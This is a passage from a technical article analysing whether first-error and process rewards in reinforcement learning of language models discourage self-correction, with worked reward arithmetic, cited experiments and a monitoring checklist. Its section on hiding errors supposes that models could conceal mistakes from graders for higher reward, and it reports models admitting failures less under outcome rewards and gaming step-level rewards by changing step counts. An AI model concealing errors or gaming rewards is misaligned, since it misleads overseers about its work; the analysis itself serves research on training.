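| In a right rollout | +1 | +0.8 |
| Before the first error in a wrong rollout | −1 | −0.2 |
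| From the first error on in a wrong rollout | −1 | −1.2 |

VPPO with α = 0.5 gives +0.4, −0.1 and −0.6 if it rewards all four tokens. Doubling these to account for GRPO's division by 0.5 gives exactly Cliff's figures. The match depends on half the group being right. Cliff's reward for a sound opening is in effect the group's success rate, while VPPO's is always α, so VPPO rewards sound openings more on hard questions.

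If the checker is reliable, a successful recovery keeps full credit. The recovered solution to 17 × 24 + 13 ends at 421, so all eight of its steps get +0.8, the same as in a solution without errors. VPPO doesn't use its PRM on such a rollout.

VPPO can penalise a repair inside a failed rollout. Suppose the model corrects 58 to 68, gets 408, and then adds 13 incorrectly to reach 431. The PRM should flag the 58, and every step from that one on gets the lowest advantage, including the two that made the repair. This happens more often when PRMs flag errors too early. Liu and colleagues consider early flags harmless because they never lead to a reward for a wrong step, but early flags also cause sound steps to be penalised.

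Cliff may penalize the repair in the same rollout less, because the teacher is prompted never to flag a failed attempt that the student later corrects. A teacher that follows this instruction would put the first mistake at 431, and the repair would get −0.2 instead of −1.2.

Even when a repair falls in the penalised part, the extra penalty is small. It is 0.2 in this example, and Han and colleagues report that b was about 0.05 in their training. It also applies to every token in the group, including those in solutions that build on the error. After a mistake, the incentive to repair it should depend on how much more reward the model would get for repairing it than for carrying on. A right ending scores 2 more than a wrong one under both GRPO (+1 against −1) and Cliff (+0.8 against −1.2). Neither Cliff nor VPPO therefore clearly discourages self-correction, but both miss a chance to reward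 a good repair when a later mistake makes the answer wrong.

When every rollout fails a question, GRPO gets no training signal from it, and Cliff skips it. VPPO would give +0.3 to the sound openings in the example and −0.2 to everything after the first error, so repairs in these rollouts would get a small penalty instead of none. Tokens that build on the error get the same −0.2, so on average this shouldn't favour either repairing the error or building on it.

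All of this is arithmetic about rewards. Han et al. and Liu et al. report accuracy, length and the position of errors, but not how often their models recovered from errors before and after training, so the actual effect on self-correction is unknown.

### Where discouragement is more likely

The reassuring result depends on a right answer earning full credit, and under Cliff it sometimes doesn't. The checker checks the teacher's reference solution, but the teacher appears to decide whether each rollout is right. In one published example, a solution counts the three-digit numbers with an odd number of even digits. It allows five even digits in the hundreds place instead of four, but other errors cancel this one and the total, 450, is correct. The teacher catches the faulty counts even though the checker accepts the answer.

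A teacher that reasonably rejects lucky answers could also reject recovered solutions. Suppose one of the two right rollouts in the four-rollout example is a recovered solution, and the teacher marks it wrong from its fifth token. The group then has one right rollout and three wrong ones, and the repair gets −0.75 instead of +0.8. If a teacher rejected half of all recovered solutions, repairing an error would bring roughly half the benefit it should.

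The teacher's prompt counters this with the statement that a solution with a matching final answer is almost always correct. Even so, the teachers and the checker agreed on only 85% to 90% of rollouts during training, and in some of the disagreements the teacher rejected a right answer. Han and colleagues don't say how many of those rejected answers were recoveries.

The risk grows when no checker is available to vet the reference solution. When given a wrong reference, Qwen3-32B mostly erred by rejecting right answers. It appears to have rejected 36 of 50, compared with 9 when the reference was correct, and Gemma3-27B rejected 44, compared with 7. Cliff still worked without the checker's filter when the teacher was the frontier model, with accuracy in mathematics falling by less than a point. With weaker teachers and no filter, Phi-4-mini scored slightly lower than it did with ordinary GRPO.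 Those losses are across all solutions, and nobody has measured whether they are largest for solutions that recover from an error.

Using PRM scores directly as reward is riskier still. In Liu and colleagues' version of the Mixed method, the average step score makes up 80% of the reward and a correct answer makes up 20%. The table shows the rewards under two PRMs for the recovered solution from the comparison of scoring rules and for its rival, which is wrong but scores 0.80 at every step.

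| Solution | Average step score | Reward for the answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered, with a PRM whose scores rise after the repair | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Recovered, with a PRM that scores every step from the slip on at 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Wrong rival, 0.80 at every step | 0.80 | 0 | 0.64 |

The second PRM gives a higher reward to a bland wrong answer than to a right answer reached by correcting a mistake. A PRM trained on labels that mark the steps after the first error as negative may behave like this. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Mixed was less accurate than GRPO for all three models, though the results don't show that a loss of self-correction was the reason.

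The method in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) also rewards individual parts of a solution and penalises wrong ones even when the final answer is right. With full labels, it would penalise steps 3 and 4 of the worked example and reward the repair in steps 5 to 8. It would penalise the repair too if it used later-steps-negative labels. Penalising the error is sensible if the model still gets credit for fixing it.

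A length limit can also unintentionally discourage self-correction. Cliff and VPPO both train with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and Cliff treats a rollout that exceeds the limit as wrong from its first token. Without this rule, a teacher could approve a long solution that never finishes. But a model that discovers a mistake late may not have enough tokens left to fix it.

### Could a model learn to hide its errors?

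Graders miss some mistakes, but a correction like "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, not 58" makes the mistake easy to find. If the grader penalises the errors it finds, a model might get a higher reward by fixing its mistakes without mentioning them, or by leaving them uncorrected, than by openly correcting them. This is an inference from how the rewards work, and no experiment described here has tested it on corrections within a solution.

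How strongly training discourages self-correction depends on the grader. A process reward model (PRM) that scores each step from the text so far has already scored step 3 when the model corrects it in step 5. The correction can lower the scores of step 5 and later steps, but not the score of step 3. A teacher that reads the whole rollout can mark step 3 as the first mistake. In a failed rollout under Cliff, that would change the advantage of the tokens between step 3 and the next mistake from −0.2 to −1.2. A reliable answer checker removes most of the incentive to hide mistakes, because a right answer earns full credit whether or not the model admits one.

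The closest experiment, by Feng and colleagues, studied whether a model admits that its final answer failed. In their main task, the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first taught the model to report failures, then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only success. Since a report of failure appears only in failed rollouts, its tokens should tend to get a negative advantage, and they did in all 517 groups where the researchers could make the comparison. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, exempting the report from this penalty raised the rate of admission by an average of 19 percentage points.

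However, the penalty did not consistently reduce how often the model admitted its failures. The model admitted 67.7% of them before reinforcement learning and an average of 62.8% afterwards, across 20 runs. Ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below, with final rates between 26% and 90%.

Admitting a failure at the end also differs from correcting an error partway through. When a model says "I was wrong" and then successfully repairs the error, the admission is part of a correct rollout, so GRPO rewards it. The experiment shows that outcome-based rewards can affect how a model talks about its mistakes, but it doesn't show that models learn to conceal errors they could fix.

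### Training that strengthened recovery

Rewarding only the final answer can improve recovery from mistakes. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO on multi-turn tasks. They inserted a wrong action and let both versions continue from the same point. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, the trained version then succeeded 51.3% of the time and the original 38.6%. On programming tasks, the rates were 38.5% and 22.9%.

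Zhu and colleagues have evidence that training on outcomes improved the model's recovery from errors specifically, rather than its performance in general. Just after an error, the trained version chose the better next action 65.7% of the time in FrozenLake and 67.3% in programming. In ordinary situations, it did so only 42.8% and 46.8% of the time, so it was if anything slightly worse at single steps.

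Training helped only when the model had enough turns. With the usual number, the trained version solved 72.4% of FrozenLake tasks within eight attempts, compared with 61.6% for the original. With a quarter as many turns, it solved 28.7%, compared with 30.3% for the original.

Zhu and colleagues also trained agents in FrozenLake with exact rewards for each action, and this helped when the agents had few turns. They scored those agents on task success, not on recovery from inserted errors. Nobody appears to have published a test that compares recovery before and after training with first-error rewards, although this design would suit it well.

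For written reasoning, the best-known evidence is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek-R1's developers described, in which a model trained with outcome rewards stopped to reconsider its approach. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call such evidence anecdotal and note that developers seldom release versions of a model from partway through training, so outsiders can't trace when the behaviour appeared. *Inherited, Not Invented* found that, even before reinforcement learning, its model wrote "Wait" after many planted errors, and that it did so more often afterwards.

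Outcome rewards may also teach self-correction slowly. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) argues that self-correction rarely emerges in models that reason about images because few rollouts go from a wrong answer to a right one. The paper pairs rollouts to create more such examples. Zhu and colleagues' agents may have learned more easily because they could see from the game or a failed program test that something had gone wrong.

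There are also signs that rewarding individual steps need not suppress reflection. The Qwen model's answers averaged 1,506 tokens with Cliff and 1,279 with GRPO. Longer answers have more room for corrections, but this is weak evidence that the model made any. Han and colleagues show that Cliff encourages longer answers more readily than GRPO. GRPO does so only when correct rollouts are longer than incorrect ones. If λ = 0 and the first error comes 40% of the way through each incorrect rollout, Cliff does so whenever correct rollouts are at least 60% as long as incorrect ones.

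Conditional Reward Modeling gives somewhat better evidence. Zhang and colleagues counted phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" per 1,000 tokens during reinforcement learning without an answer checker. The count rose steadily with their reward model, along with accuracy on MATH500. It barely rose with an ordinary PRM or with PQM, and accuracy collapsed early with both of them.

This is encouraging because, under the conditional reward, a correction can't recover the reward lost to an error. But the phrases may appear without any real correction, as earlier studies of reflection found. The comparison with the ordinary PRM also doesn't show that PRMs suppress correction, because the models trained with it and with PQM had begun to fill their answers with repetition, which would have reduced almost any useful behaviour.

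### Training on recovery directly

Developers can give a model practice at correcting itself. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, did this with ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They had a model attempt about 3,000 mathematics problems eight times each. They cut each failed attempt off halfway, sampled five new continuations, and kept those that reached the right answer. They then trained the model only on these continuations, with the first half of the failed attempt as context, so that it would learn to correct mistakes without learning to make them.

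In the worked example, this could mean cutting a failed solution after step 4, where the model writes 398, and training on a continuation that identifies the 58 and reaches 421.

The baseline was rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains on the same number of solutions that were correct from the start. Accuracy is given as a percentage.

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Right solutions | Recovered solutions |
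|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 34.7 | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Minerva | 37.6 | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Minerva | 43.8 | 47.4 | 50.7 |

Combining the two kinds of data also worked better than using either alone. With 10,000 examples, a model trained on a mixture of 4,000 right solutions and 6,000 recovered ones scored 62.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 60.0% for recovered solutions only and 52.2% for right solutions only.

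Chen and colleagues also counted phrases. On AIME 2024, the model trained on recovered solutions wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 60 and 29 for the other model. They did not measure how often it repaired an actual error. Cutting at the halfway point also left some openings without a mistake, so the model sometimes practised finishing a sound solution. A developer with a first-error PRM or a good judge could instead cut just after the located error, and vary the delay so the model also learns to catch older mistakes.

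Reinforcement learning can start from flawed openings as well. *Self-ReSET* (2026) applies this to safety. It stores pieces of unsafe reasoning, starts new rollouts from them, and rewards the model for returning to a safe answer. Liu and colleagues suggest storing sound openings for reuse in mathematics, but a developer who wanted the model to practice recovery would store flawed ones.

Some methods include correction in the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), also about safety, a response gets +1 if it never breaks the rules, and also +1 if it breaks them, backtracks and continues well. A violation without backtracking gets −1, and backtracking from something harmless gets −0.5. Correcting a violation therefore scores the same as never making one, so the model gains nothing by making errors in order to correct them. A version for mathematics would need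 a judge that can tell a real repair from a false one, and few PRMs have been tested on this.

*R2-Write* (2026) applies a similar idea to essays and other open-ended writing. Its reward checks whether a reflection identifies a real problem, whether the proposed revision fits the marking criteria, and whether the final text includes that revision. Training with this reward improved the reflections and made the model's thinking 20% shorter than ordinary reinforcement learning did, so more self-correction doesn't have to mean more text.

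### What to monitor during a run

Accuracy alone won't reveal a loss of self-correction, because fewer errors can offset it. Zhu and colleagues used the most direct test. Before training, the developer collects partial solutions that end just after an error, each from a different problem. At regular intervals, the current model continues each one several times, and the checker records how many continuations reach the right answer. A second run with ordinary GRPO, from the same starting model, shows what would have happened without the step-level reward.

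The table lists this test and other measures that help to explain a change in it.

| What to track | Warning sign | Another explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the fixed set of flawed openings | Falls, or rises less than with GRPO alone | The model no longer writes openings like these, so fresh ones may give a different result |
| Average advantage of steps that repair an error, and of steps that build on one | Repairs get no more than steps that build on the error | Most of the repaired solutions failed later for another reason |
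| Right answers that the teacher rejects, counted separately for recovered and error-free solutions | A higher rate for recovered solutions | More of the recovered solutions were lucky |
| Errors that people find but the grader missed | The share grows | The solutions have become longer or harder to follow |
| Explicit corrections per error | Falls | The model now repairs errors without comment |
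| Solutions that hit the length limit | Rises, especially after a correction | The model is repeating itself |

The advantages are worth logging from the first day, since they can show that a reward disfavours repairs before the model's behaviour changes.

The number of steps also needs tracking, because a change in it would distort any recovery rate per step, even if the model corrected itself as often as before. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that gamed step-level rewards by changing how many steps they wrote. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, the model wrote more and more steps. Under another formula, it ended up writing only one.

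The developer also has to decide what counts as a recovery. *GTAGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents play commercial video games, checks the ten decisions after a first error and finds a recovery in 179 of 565 cases, or 31.7%. If the recording ends before the agent has recovered, the case counts as a failure even though its outcome is unknown, so the true rate may be higher. During training, this rule could also make recovery appear to decline, because solutions that grow longer will hit the length limit more often. The developer can avoid this by reporting the cut-off cases separately.

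Partial recoveries are also worth counting separately, because an increase in them may do little to improve the final answer. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. The agent finished the task in 60.0% of runs where it recovered from every error, 18.0% where it recovered from only some, and 20.6% where it recovered from none. Complete recovery is probably more common on easier tasks, so the difference isn't all due to recovery.

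One training run with first-error rewards and one without them are not enough to show whether the rewards discourage self-correction. Feng and colleagues restored a half-trained model and continued its training ten times, changing only the random sampling from that point. The share of failures the model admitted by the end ranged from 11% to 88%, while its success at the task varied much less. If recovery varies as widely, a developer who compares one run of each kind could easily mistake chance for an effect of the reward. Several runs of each, even with a smaller model, would give a more reliable answer.
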